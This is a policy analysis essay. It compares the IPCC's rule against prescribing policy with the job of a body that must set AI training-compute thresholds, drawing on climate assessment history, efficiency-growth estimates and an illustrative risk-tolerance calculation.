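# The IPCC's "Policy-Relevant but Not Policy-Prescriptive" Rule and Bodies That Must Set AI Compute Thresholds

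## The IPCC's rule and AI compute thresholds

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments and, under its own rules, does not tell them what to do about the findings. A body that reviews compute thresholds for artificial intelligence (AI) has nearly the opposite job. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty, review or ban applies to an AI model, and someone has to choose that amount. A panel that surveyed the evidence on thresholds but declined to name a number would not give the regulator what it had asked for.

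### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member states. According to the IPCC, their delegates meet in plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report. According to a factsheet from the IPCC (2024), hundreds of volunteer scientists, not the governments, write the reports. They are divided into three working groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions respectively. They assess existing literature rather than doing new research for the reports.

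In *Origin and Design*, a history of the panel's founding, Skodvin describes giving membership to states as a novel and risky choice. An earlier advisory group had only six experts, and one observer likened them to private consultants. The meteorologist Bert Bolin, later the IPCC's first chair, told a colleague in the mid-1980s that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part. Skodvin thinks the United States probably also wanted more control over a process that might end in demands for government action.

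Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting that drafts an outline. The plenary then decides whether to produce the report and sets its scope, schedule and budget. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's bureau, a small group of elected officers, selects from the nominees, aiming for a range of scientific views and regions. Livingston notes in *Reports*, a study of how these documents are produced, that early agreement on the outline matters because people involved expect it to make governments more likely to accept the finished text.

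Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the authors' first draft. Experts and governments then review the second draft together with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, which presents the main findings in around 30 pages. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors have considered every substantive comment, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. Authors must also record scientifically valid views that do not fit the consensus. Governments comment in writing on the summary once more before the report and summary go to a plenary session.

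There the governments endorse it, in one of three ways depending on the document:

- Approval is for the Summary for Policymakers. Delegates discuss and agree the text line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it.
- Adoption is for the longer part of the Synthesis Report, which draws the three working groups together. Delegates go through it section by section, roughly a page or less at a time.
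- Acceptance is for the full underlying chapters. Nobody goes through the lines. By accepting them, governments declare that the chapters give "a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter", and the lead authors stay responsible for the content.

In another factsheet, the IPCC (2024) says this endorsement underpins a report's authority. Endorsement also gives the summary some influence over the underlying science, because once governments have approved the summary, authors may still change the chapters where needed to make them consistent with it.

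Consensus at this scale is slow. On 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027 but postponed a decision on the timetable for the seventh assessment, which began in 2023, to a meeting in Singapore in March. Six consecutive in-person meetings had failed to settle the two matters. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), the deadlock is over whether all three main reports should appear in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the UN's periodic review of progress on climate goals. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release on the deal "misleading" and told the newspaper *Le Figaro* that work would continue under very difficult conditions.

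### The neutrality clause and the slogan

The rule against prescribing has more than one wording. The formal one is in the *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (IPCC, 2013), which the panel approved in 1998 and has amended several times since. Its second paragraph states that "IPCC reports should be neutral with respect to policy". The same sentence allows reports to deal objectively with scientific, technical and socio-economic factors relevant to applying particular policies. The principles are not a treaty. The IPCC has no legal personality, as Leclerc points out in *Procedures*, and its rules coexist with many unwritten habits.

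The better-known wording is a slogan that the IPCC (2010) used in a February 2010 statement, which gave the panel's goal as providing "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" information. The current factsheet repeats the phrase and explains that assessments may project the climate under different scenarios and discuss what various responses would imply, but "they do not tell policymakers what actions to take". The word "prescriptive" does not appear in the *Principles*. The detailed procedures use a hybrid wording, defining the Summary for Policymakers as "policy-relevant but policy-neutral".

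Being neutral means favouring no policy over another, which is harder than not prescribing one. A report that listed only the costs of a carbon tax and only the benefits of a subsidy would prescribe nothing, but hardly anyone would call it neutral. The difference matters for a body that sets thresholds, because recommending a number is policy-prescriptive, although the review of evidence behind it might still be fair to all the options.

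### What a compute threshold measures

AI developers train a model by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on data. One arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is usually measured as the total number of FLOP used to train it. Regulators write these totals as powers of ten because the numbers are so long. For example, 10^24 is a one followed by 24 zeros.

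The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars and that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, used about four times that much compute. Sixteen H100s, a type of specialised AI chip, would need two years to perform 10^24 FLOP.

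The mildest use of a threshold is to require developers to tell the authorities about any training run that exceeds it. A threshold can also trigger safety duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, and laws now in force use thresholds for both purposes. The strictest use is to ban training above the threshold, as MIRI's proposed agreement would do at 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to declare the run, get approval in advance and accept monitoring. The governing body could change these thresholds later.

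Although the worry is about what models can do, MIRI favors counting the computation used to train them because a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training, when it may be too late. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the chips. It tracks capability reasonably well, though only roughly. Better data or methods can make a smaller run beat a larger one, and models can improve further after the main training run or with extra computation during use. There are also still disputes about how to count training compute.

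MIRI writes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher, and it calls its threshold of 10^24 a gamble and a current best guess. It deliberately set the number well below the compute used to train the leading models, reasoning that a driver in fog who knows of a cliff ahead should brake. A body that only assesses evidence could have reported the uncertainty without choosing a number, but MIRI needed one because it was drafting an agreement.

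### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation it takes to reach a given capability. It improves as researchers find better model designs and training methods, so a fixed threshold lets through more capable models over time. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a training run of *T* FLOP will achieve what takes *T* × *g*^*t* FLOP today. To hold the permitted capability steady, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by *g* every year.

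For some time the standard value of *g* was about 3, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. The paper also estimates that computation per dollar grows about 1.3x a year, which lets more people afford a given number of FLOP but doesn't change what those FLOP can achieve.

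Newer estimates are mostly higher and vary more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study and gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x a year. An appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the rate more directly, by identifying models that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model and calculating how fast the requirement fell. The median is around 10x a year, but individual estimates range from 2x to 400x, and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". MIRI also reads recent data as showing a trend much faster than 3x. The most recent central estimate is therefore about 10x a year, but it is based on limited data, and a regulator would be wise to plan for anything from 3x to 10x.

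The choice within that range makes a great difference. The table applies the formula above to a threshold fixed at 10^24 FLOP.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What a 10^24 run is worth after 2 years, in today's FLOP | After 5 years | Time until the threshold is 100 times too loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
| 3x | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.2 years |
| 6x | 3.6 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 2.6 years |
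| 10x | 10^26 | 10^29 | 2 years |

MIRI's two thresholds also differ by a factor of 100. If algorithmic efficiency improved 10x a year, a run at 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, would within two years match one the agreement had banned at the start. MIRI sees the problem, and its agreement would restrict algorithm research as well as compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates the finding of Ho and colleagues as an efficiency gain of 2.83x a year, a doubling every eight months. It attributes much of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs far more than small ones: the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and quantity of data. Compute budgets were growing about fourfold a year over the same period, so what looked like steady progress over time may largely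 have been an effect of scale. That would help the regulator, because small runs would gain less each year than the headline rate implies, and a cap that stopped budgets from growing would itself slow some of the efficiency gains that erode it. The evidence is partly extrapolated, though, so it would be rash to rely on it when setting a ban.

Growth in training compute causes a separate problem for fixed thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. A threshold that covers only a few leading developers when a legislature passes it will cover many more a few years later, even as the models just below it become more capable. It can end up covering developers it was not meant to cover while missing models with the capabilities it was meant to catch.

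### Legitimacy and procedure

A threshold-setting body will thus have to revise its number often, on weak evidence, and under scrutiny from companies and governments that stand to lose from the answer. The IPCC is an obvious place to look for methods, and at least one other field has borrowed from it. IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, used the IPCC's procedures as a reference when drafting its own. But IPBES, like the IPCC, is an assessing body. Whether the model suits a body that must set a number depends on two questions.

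One question is whether the IPCC's legitimacy depends on not prescribing. Legitimacy here means that those concerned accept a body's output as rightful, even if they dislike it. If governments accept IPCC reports because the reports leave the decision to them, a body that sets thresholds cannot expect the same acceptance. Bolin's remark suggests that legitimacy can also come from participation, since countries trust an assessment that their own people took part in. A body that recommends numbers could offer participation too.

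It is also unclear whether the IPCC's procedures would work for setting prescriptive rules. Delegates who dislike a sentence can often agree on a vaguer one, but they have much less room to compromise on a number. The procedures are also slow. The IPCC's completed assessment cycles since 1990 have each taken five to nine years, and even at the older rate of 3x a year, a threshold left unchanged for five years would be 243 times too loose. IPBES was modelled on the IPCC but allows a fast-track assessment, which Leclerc says gives it a responsiveness that the IPCC lacks.

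## What counts as a policy prescription

An expert body can produce four kinds of output: findings, conditional statements, recommendations and binding decisions. Only the last two are prescriptions. A finding is a claim about how things are or will probably be. A conditional statement has the form "to reach goal G with probability P, X is needed", and leaves the reader to choose G and P. A recommendation tells a decision-maker to do X. A binding decision obliges people to do X.

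One way to tell them apart is to ask what a government would have to dispute to ignore the statement. It can reject a finding only by thinking it false. It can accept a conditional statement and still do nothing, because it doesn't want G or would settle for a lower P. It can reject a recommendation because it has other priorities, even if it agrees with all the science behind it. A binding decision applies whether or not the people under it agree.

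| Output | Climate example | Compute example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Human activities have warmed the planet by around 1.1 °C. | Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5x a year. |
| Conditional statement | To hold warming close to 1.5 °C, the world must cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. | To hold permitted capability steady while algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a regulator must cut its threshold by two-thirds every year. |
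| Recommendation | Governments should cut carbon dioxide emissions by 45% by 2030. | Governments should ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. |
| Binding decision | Developed countries shall convert methane into its carbon dioxide equivalent using a particular IPCC table. | Developers must notify the authorities of any training run above a number stated in law. |

Governments cited the warming figure at their Glasgow climate summit, in a decision published by the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC, 2021).

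The same number can appear in any row. A ban above 10^24 FLOP is a recommendation when MIRI proposes it, because MIRI has no authority to impose it. The ban would become a binding decision if states, which have that authority, signed MIRI's treaty, though its wording might not change at all.

### Relevance, neutrality and not prescribing

The table only tests for prescription. It does not test for neutrality, or for relevance, which means that a decision-maker could use the information.

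Neutrality is the hardest of the three to defend. In 2017, the philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown concluded that the IPCC's claim to policy-neutrality is "extremely misleading", and that misunderstandings of the claim had damaged the panel's work and image. They also looked for a reading of "neutral" that would be a sensible goal and would fit what the IPCC does. On their account, the IPCC tells governments that something needs to be done and that they have a range of options, but not which to choose, so it can be neutral between responses to climate change without being neutral about whether to respond.

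The IPCC's principles support that reading. Their first paragraph directs the panel to work on actions in support of the UNFCCC process, and the UNFCCC is a treaty to prevent dangerous climate change. A government that thought climate change was harmless would have reason to complain that the panel had taken a side before it started writing its reports.

The principles also depend on people being able to tell a scientific disagreement from a political one. If delegates cannot reach consensus, differing scientific views go into the scientific document, while differences over policy go into the record of the meeting. Someone has to decide which kind of disagreement it is, and delegates often argue about that decision.

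In a companion paper, *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, Brown and Havstad trace the assumption to what they call the linear model of science advice, in which scientists supply the facts and policymakers then add the values. They cite the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who argues that the model could work only where the science is fairly certain and people share the same values. Compute thresholds meet neither condition, because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would take, and a company that sells AI models will not weigh the danger as MIRI does.

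IPCC authors mostly accept the division of labour. In *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?*, Gundersen interviewed climate scientists who had written for the panel and found that they held value-free science as an ideal. But it conflicted with their views on scientists' moral responsibility and their wish to produce something policymakers could use, especially when governments asked them about the word "dangerous".

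### "Dangerous" climate change

Article 2 of the UNFCCC commits its parties to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system", but it gives no number for that level. The article, as reproduced in the IPCC's *Climate Change 2001 Synthesis Report* (2001), adds that the world should reach this level in time for ecosystems to adapt naturally, and without threatening food production or sustainable economic development.

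At a meeting in San José in April 1999, the IPCC approved nine questions for its third assessment, all based on government submissions (IPCC, 2001). The first was what science could contribute to determining what counts as dangerous. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2001* (2001) answered that science can provide essential evidence but that the decisions are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, said in a 2003 speech that it was for others to determine the dangerous level and that authors must not cross "the storm front" into prescription.

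The authors still wanted to help governments judge the risks, so they drew the "burning embers" diagram. It has five columns, one for each "reason for concern": threatened ecosystems and other unique systems, extreme weather, the uneven distribution of harm, total economic impact, and large abrupt changes such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Each column shades from white through yellow to red as the temperature rises. A reader can look across the columns at 2 °C, see how red each one is, and decide whether that is too much risk.

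In his doctoral thesis, the geographer Martin Mahony used interviews and review comments to reconstruct how the authors chose the diagram's colours. An early draft had one threshold of harm running across all the columns. A later one used green at the bottom, like a traffic light, until the authors noticed that people took green to mean no risk. Another had a patch of blue for the economic gains that some studies found at low levels of warming, but the authors dropped it because other studies found losses from the start. They had no formula for where the colours should change. One economist on the team said they looked at the evidence, then used value judgements, and deliberately blurred the edges so that nobody would read the diagram as an on-off switch. Another recalled that the final version had more red than the team had agreed on, because everyone was tired of fighting about it and assumed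 that nobody would take the diagram seriously.

Government reviewers objected in opposite directions. An American reviewer objected that the 2001 chapter implied the evidence was good enough to inform policymakers and therefore to support recommendations. The reviewer called the evidence on impacts "very speculative". A German reviewer thought the diagram too reassuring because it seemed to show harm beginning only after another degree or two of warming, although coral reefs were already bleaching and glaciers retreating. The reviewer added that, when printed in black and white, the figure suggested that serious effects would start at 2 or 3 °C.

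The argument continued in the next assessment, published in 2007. An American reviewer wrote that the chapter "strays too far from the science into normative policy judgements" and should be cut unless it was heavily rewritten. The German government wanted more on warming of up to 2 °C, partly because politicians were discussing that limit. The authors declined, saying that individual policy goals were beyond the chapter's scope. The Chinese government praised a sentence stating that science alone cannot define dangerous interference and asked the authors to keep it.

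A change of wording can achieve little. In one case, a draft graph labelled a threshold "DAI-EU", for dangerous anthropogenic interference as the European Union defined it, which was 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was a political matter. The authors agreed and renamed the line a "representative threshold of 1.4°C". The line stayed in the same place because the new figure was measured from 1990, when the world was already about 0.6 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

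The 2007 Summary for Policymakers left out an updated version of the embers figure. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who coordinated the chapter, blamed the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Opponents also had a procedural argument, because the new figure was not in the underlying chapter. For the next assessment, authors proposed a version with dotted lines tied to the 1.5 and 2 °C targets. At the approval session in 2014, the United Kingdom, with Slovenia's support, proposed removing all the dotted lines "so as to appear scientifically neutral". Removing the lines makes the figure look less like advice, but the authors must still decide at what temperature the red begins.

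By the definitions above, the embers are findings. Nobody on the author team told governments to limit warming to 2 °C, and the first American objection confuses informing a decision with recommending one. But these findings contain value judgements, because somebody has to decide how bad the harm is before colouring a level of warming red. A panel on compute would face the same problem. It could draw a diagram with FLOP on the vertical axis and columns for help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks and loss of human control, and never mention a threshold. Companies would still object to colouring 10^25 FLOP red, and campaigners would object to leaving 10^24 white.

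### The figures in the 1.5 °C report

The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming is an easier case because governments had already chosen the goal. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, they agreed to keep warming well below 2 °C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Little was known about the lower figure, so, according to the IPCC (2022), they invited the panel to assess the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and the emissions pathways that would limit warming to that level.

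The best-known result is about model pathways with "no or limited overshoot" of 1.5 °C, in which the temperature never goes far above the limit. In these pathways, according to the IPCC (2018), carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The middle half of the pathways show cuts of 40 to 60% and net zero between 2045 and 2055. The result is worded as a finding about models, but a government can read it as a statement of roughly what is required if it wants to meet this goal. The statement does not include the probability that a 45% cut would keep warming near 1.5 °C, and the ranges do not provide it because they describe only how much the pathways differ.

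Some news outlets kept the condition, including Research Professional News, which wrote that emissions would need to fall by about 45% "to meet the target". Others dropped it, including the trade outlet pv Europe, which headlined its story on a later IPCC report about cutting emissions, published in 2022, as a call from the IPCC to halve emissions by 2030.

The most famous misreading of the IPCC's 2018 report was that the world had 12 years left to avoid catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traced this misreading. The report estimated that at the current rate warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years after publication. Headline writers turned the near end of that range into a deadline. This was the last step in a long series of translations, which had turned "dangerous" into a temperature, the temperature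 into a carbon dioxide budget, and the budget into a date.

Changing the condition can also make the statement false. At the Glasgow summit in 2021, a draft decision stated that limiting warming to 1.5 °C "by 2100" required a 45% cut in emissions by 2030. Allen (2021), who had coordinated the report's opening chapter, objected in *"1.5 °C by 2100" in the draft decision text* that this was untrue. If only the temperature in 2100 counts, the world could overshoot 1.5 °C, put off cutting emissions until after 2030, and then remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air late in the century. One of the report's own scenarios came close to that. Allen proposed replacing "by 2100" with "with no or limited overshoot", the goal to which the 45% figure applied. The report took that phrase to mean an overshoot of less than 0.1 °C.

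Dates can also be misread. In the 2022 report, emissions peak "at the latest before 2025" in pathways that limit warming, and many readers concluded that emissions could safely rise for three more years. Scientists involved in the report said this was wrong and that emissions had to fall at once, according to The ASEAN Post's *Climate Change* (2022).

Under the four-way distinction, the 2030 figures are conditional statements, and people who took them for instructions had left out the condition. Asayama and colleagues still hold the IPCC partly responsible, because its silence about the 12-year deadline seemed to endorse it. They think the panel should challenge the deadline openly and accept that its work is already political. They seem right about the deadline, but challenging it would be less of a break with the IPCC's rule than they suggest, because the panel would be publicly repeating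 its own statement with the condition restored, without telling anyone what to do.

The panel's rule does not allow it to choose a new goal when the old one fails. Sam Dean, a climate scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre's *UN Environment Programme*, expects warming to exceed 1.5 °C within a few years. Once that happens, the statement about how to avoid it will still be true but no longer useful, and governments will have to decide what to aim for next.

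### Pathways that rely on carbon capture

Many of the pathways to 1.5 or 2 °C depend on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS), which means growing plants that take carbon dioxide out of the air, burning them for energy, and burying the carbon dioxide from the chimney. Nobody had tried this at anything close to the scale the models assumed. The IPCC did not recommend BECCS, but some researchers think the panel promoted it anyway.

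They argue, roughly, that IPCC assessments can shape policy without anyone needing to make a recommendation. In their account, governments set a temperature goal and ask how to reach it. Modellers look for low-cost routes, and a technology that removes carbon later in the century, such as BECCS, makes a strict goal affordable in the models. The IPCC then assesses the published pathways. Because BECCS appears in so many of them, under the panel's authority, it starts to look unavoidable, and governments write it into their plans. Options that the models leave out, such as an economy that stops growing, don't gain the same standing.

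Beck and Mahony (2018), in *Politics of anticipation*, conclude that producing pathways puts great strain on the ideal of scientific neutrality, and that assessments should systematically take their own political effects into account. Ottmar Edenhofer, a former co-chair of the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch had described IPCC authors as map-makers who show policymakers the available routes. Beck and Jeroen Oomen later put the point more sharply, arguing that the panel had also been a "corridor-maker", narrowing the routes to a few. Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist go further in a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Part V* (2022), describing the pathways in the 1.5 °C report as its recommendations and predicting that readers will take the large amounts of nuclear power and carbon removal in them as advocacy.

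The report's four illustrative pathways differ a good deal, and a government can accept all four as accurate and adopt none, so it is a mistake to call them recommendations. The causal claim is also weaker than it looks. National scenarios did increasingly feature BECCS after 2015, but governments under pressure to meet hard targets might have turned to carbon removal anyway. Lidskog and Sundqvist themselves cite De Pryck's warning that people assert a direct causal link from IPCC reports to policy more often than they demonstrate one. That warning should apply to the panel's critics as well as its admirers.

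The weaker version of the argument still holds. A conditional statement has the form "X is needed for G", but a set of models can show only that X was part of the routes somebody tried. If nobody modelled the alternatives, "needed" is too strong, and the error favours whatever the modellers included. A panel on compute could make the same error if it reported that keeping some risk below 1% requires a cap of 10^25 FLOP without having examined the effects of controls on chip sales or on algorithm research. The panel would not have recommended a cap, but legislators would conclude that they had no other choice.

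The four-way distinction classifies both the embers and the pathways, but it doesn't settle the dispute over either. Critics object to where the authors put the red in the embers and which options the modellers tried for the pathways. A panel can get both wrong and still fully comply with the rule against prescription.

### IPCC numbers that became obligatory

Some numbers from the IPCC's work on measuring emissions are now binding on almost every country in the world, although the panel never prescribed them.

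Greenhouse gases differ in how strongly they warm the planet and how long they last, so a country must convert them to a common unit to report a single total. The conversion factors, called global warming potentials (GWPs), compare the warming effect of a tonne of each gas over a chosen period with that of a tonne of carbon dioxide. A country multiplies the tonnes of each gas by its GWP and adds up the results to get a total in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The IPCC publishes the factors and revises them as the science changes. Its 1995 assessment gave methane a 100-year GWP of 21 and its 2013 assessment gave 28, so the same methane leak counts for a third more under the later figure. The IPCC also writes guidelines on how to estimate a country's emissions.

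Both acquired legal force in stages, through decisions by the parties to the climate treaties.

| When | Who decided | What they adopted | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the UNFCCC parties first met | The committee preparing for the meeting | IPCC draft inventory guidelines, for developed countries; GWPs | "should", provisionally, for the guidelines; "may" for GWPs |
| 1997 | UNFCCC parties, in Kyoto | Revised 1996 guidelines; 1995 GWPs | "should" in the accompanying decision; "shall" for GWPs in the Kyoto Protocol |
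| 2011 | Kyoto Protocol parties | GWPs from the 2007 assessment, for the protocol's second period | "shall" |
| 2013 | UNFCCC parties | GWPs from the 2007 assessment, for developed countries from 2015 | "shall" |
| 2022 | UNFCCC parties | GWPs from the 2013 assessment, for all countries by the end of 2024 | "shall" |

Under an early committee decision quoted by the United Nations, countries could choose whether to use GWPs until the parties had met. The draft decision from Kyoto, in UNFCCC (1997), stated that countries "should" use the IPCC's values. The Kyoto Protocol was stricter and, according to a UNFCCC slide presentation, required GWPs to be both "accepted by the IPCC and agreed by" the parties.

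Later decisions kept that second step. The 2011 switch to newer values, in a draft published by the UNFCCC (2011), and the 2013 decision for developed countries (UNFCCC, 2013) both specify which column of which IPCC table to use. In 2022 the parties adopted a table from the IPCC's 2013 assessment, "excluding the value for fossil methane", according to the text published by the UNFCCC. The IPCC had by then published a newer assessment, but under the Paris Agreement's rules, newer values count only once the parties agree on them (UNFCCC, 2022). Countries may also report additional figures using other metrics.

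Other bodies have chosen different values from the same tables. The board that runs the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme for trading emissions credits under the Kyoto Protocol, told projects to use the lowest GWP that any IPCC assessment gives for each gas, for reductions from 2021 onwards. The instruction, published by the UNFCCC, keeps projects from claiming extra credit by choosing the assessment with the highest value. Governments also chose the time horizon. The UNFCCC's *Common metrics*, a history of these decisions, shows that by 2002 the parties had settled on 100 years for reporting totals. A shorter period would give more weight to methane, which traps a lot of heat but does not last long. In choosing 100 years, governments made a value judgement about how much to care about the next 20 years compared with the next 100.

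The four-way distinction fits this case best, because the IPCC produced findings and methods and others turned them into law. The inventory guidelines are instructions, but they cover how to count emissions, not how much a country should emit.

A GWP is very different from a compute threshold because it converts one quantity into another and doesn't set a limit. Its nearest equivalent would be a standard method for counting training FLOP, or an official estimate of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. A closer precedent for the threshold itself appears in a list by the IPCC (2012) of treaty decisions that drew on its work. The parties used a range from the panel's 2007 assessment as a reference point when they chose the emissions cuts they wanted from developed countries, so the assessment helped to frame a limit.

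Adoption also takes time. All countries had until the end of 2024 to switch to the 2013 GWPs, eleven years after the IPCC published them. The delay did little harm because methane's factor had changed by a third in almost two decades. Algorithmic efficiency improves much faster. At 3x a year, a compute threshold left unchanged for eleven years would be about 177,000 times too loose.

A legislature could avoid the delay by writing the update into the law. The threshold might start at 10^24 FLOP and fall each year by whatever efficiency rate an expert panel had most recently published. The panel would still be issuing findings, but if it changed its estimate from 3x to 10x, that would change which training runs were legal without anyone making a further decision. The companies affected would start lobbying the panel instead of the legislature. The panel would in effect be setting thresholds,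 even if it never made a recommendation.

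## Why evidence alone does not give a compute number

A regulator that wants to cap training compute needs five inputs, and research can supply only some of them.

| Input | Evidence or choice? |
|---|---|
| The amount of compute at which training becomes dangerous | Evidence, once someone has chosen a definition of "dangerous" |
| How uncertain that estimate is | Evidence |
| The rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves | Evidence |
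| The cost of setting the limit too low | Both: economists can estimate what society would lose, but not how much the loss matters next to a catastrophe |
| The risk tolerance, meaning the probability of a bad outcome that the regulator will accept | Choice |

The compute threshold depends heavily on what counts as "dangerous". A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon probably takes much less compute than a superintelligence, so a regulator worried about the weapon needs a lower cap. The scientists who drew the burning embers diagram had the same problem when they decided where the red should begin.

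Even with a definition, the dangerous level is very hard to estimate. Estimates usually start from scaling laws, which relate the compute used in training to a model's loss, a score for how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. A company can train several small models, plot their losses and extend the curve to a much larger model. But a regulator can't tell from a predicted loss whether the model could design a virus. As MIRI explains, someone has to connect the loss to real-world abilities. One proposal is to work out how low the loss must go before nobody can distinguish the model's output from real text. Another is to use benchmark scores, which helps only if the benchmark resembles the task people are worried about. Predictions from scaling laws also depend on algorithms and data quality staying the same, and both are improving quickly.

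### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented and should not be used as estimates of the real danger. Suppose a panel believes that, with today's training methods, models become dangerous at some amount of compute *C*. It doesn't know *C*, so it describes its beliefs as a bell curve (a normal distribution) over the base-10 logarithm of *C*, with a mean of 27 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Its central estimate is 10^27 FLOP, and it thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that *C* lies between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

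A cap of *T* FLOP is too high if *C* is below *T*, because someone could then train a dangerous model legally. If the regulator will tolerate a probability *p* of that, the cap follows from

log10 *T* = 27 + 1.5 × *z*(*p*)

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction *p* of the area to its left. For a 5% tolerance, *z* is about −1.645. The logarithm of the cap is then 24.53, and the cap is 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

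To hold the risk steady, the regulator also has to divide the cap by the efficiency gain *g* every year, so the cap after *t* years is *T*(*t*) = *T*(0)/*g*^*t*.

| Tolerated chance that the cap is already too high | Cap now | Cap after two years at 3x a year | Cap after two years at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5 × 10^25 | 6.1 × 10^24 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| 5% | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 3.4 × 10^22 |
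| 1% | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 3.2 × 10^21 |

Reducing the tolerance from 20% to 1% lowers the cap about 170-fold. If efficiency improved 3x a year, it would take 4.7 years to loosen a fixed cap by as much. Every row uses the same evidence, so two regulators could agree on all of it and still set caps that differ about 170-fold.

Better evidence would narrow the gap. If the panel's standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1.5, lowering the tolerance from 20% to 1% would change the cap only 5.5-fold. The choice of tolerance matters most when the evidence is weak, and evidence about dangerous levels of compute is very weak. The 1% row is also the least reliable because it depends on the far end of the curve, which the panel knows even less about than the middle.

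A regulator can derive its tolerance from the harm that errors would do. Suppose a cap set too low does society a fixed amount of harm for every factor of ten by which it misses, and a cap set too high does *k* times as much. The cap with the lowest expected harm then has a 1/(1 + *k*) chance of being too high. A regulator that considers errors on the high side 4 times as bad would therefore choose a 20% tolerance. At 19 times the tolerance is 5%, and at 99 times it is 1%.

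This makes the tolerance easier to discuss, but the tolerance is still not a finding, because no experiment can show how many delayed medicines are as bad as a given chance of a catastrophe. The formula can also give absurd answers. Someone who counts human extinction among the possible errors might set *k* at a million, and the cap would then be about 7 × 10^19 FLOP, which is less than a single H100 chip does in a day on MIRI's figures.

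New evidence can also rule out part of the curve. The leading models took about 10^27 FLOP to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. If the regulator accepted that none of those models is dangerous, it could discard the part of the curve below 10^27 FLOP. The same three tolerances would then give caps between 1.0 × 10^27 and 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP, so the choice of tolerance would hardly matter. But before accepting that the models are safe, the regulator would have to decide how certain it needs to be.

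### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that scientists make this kind of decision whenever they accept or reject a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a value judgement.

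Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Any sensible person would want much better evidence about the drug. Rudner also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. A regulator deciding whether to allow the largest training run in history is in a fairly similar position.

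Richard Jeffrey, also a philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is, given the evidence, without accepting or rejecting it, and leave other people to act on it. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis can bear on many decisions with different stakes, so no single standard of proof suits them all. For example, a 5% chance that a run of 10^25 FLOP is dangerous might justify making developers report such runs without justifying a ban. Publishing the 5% would help with both decisions, but a panel that simply declared those runs safe would mislead whoever was writing the reporting rule.

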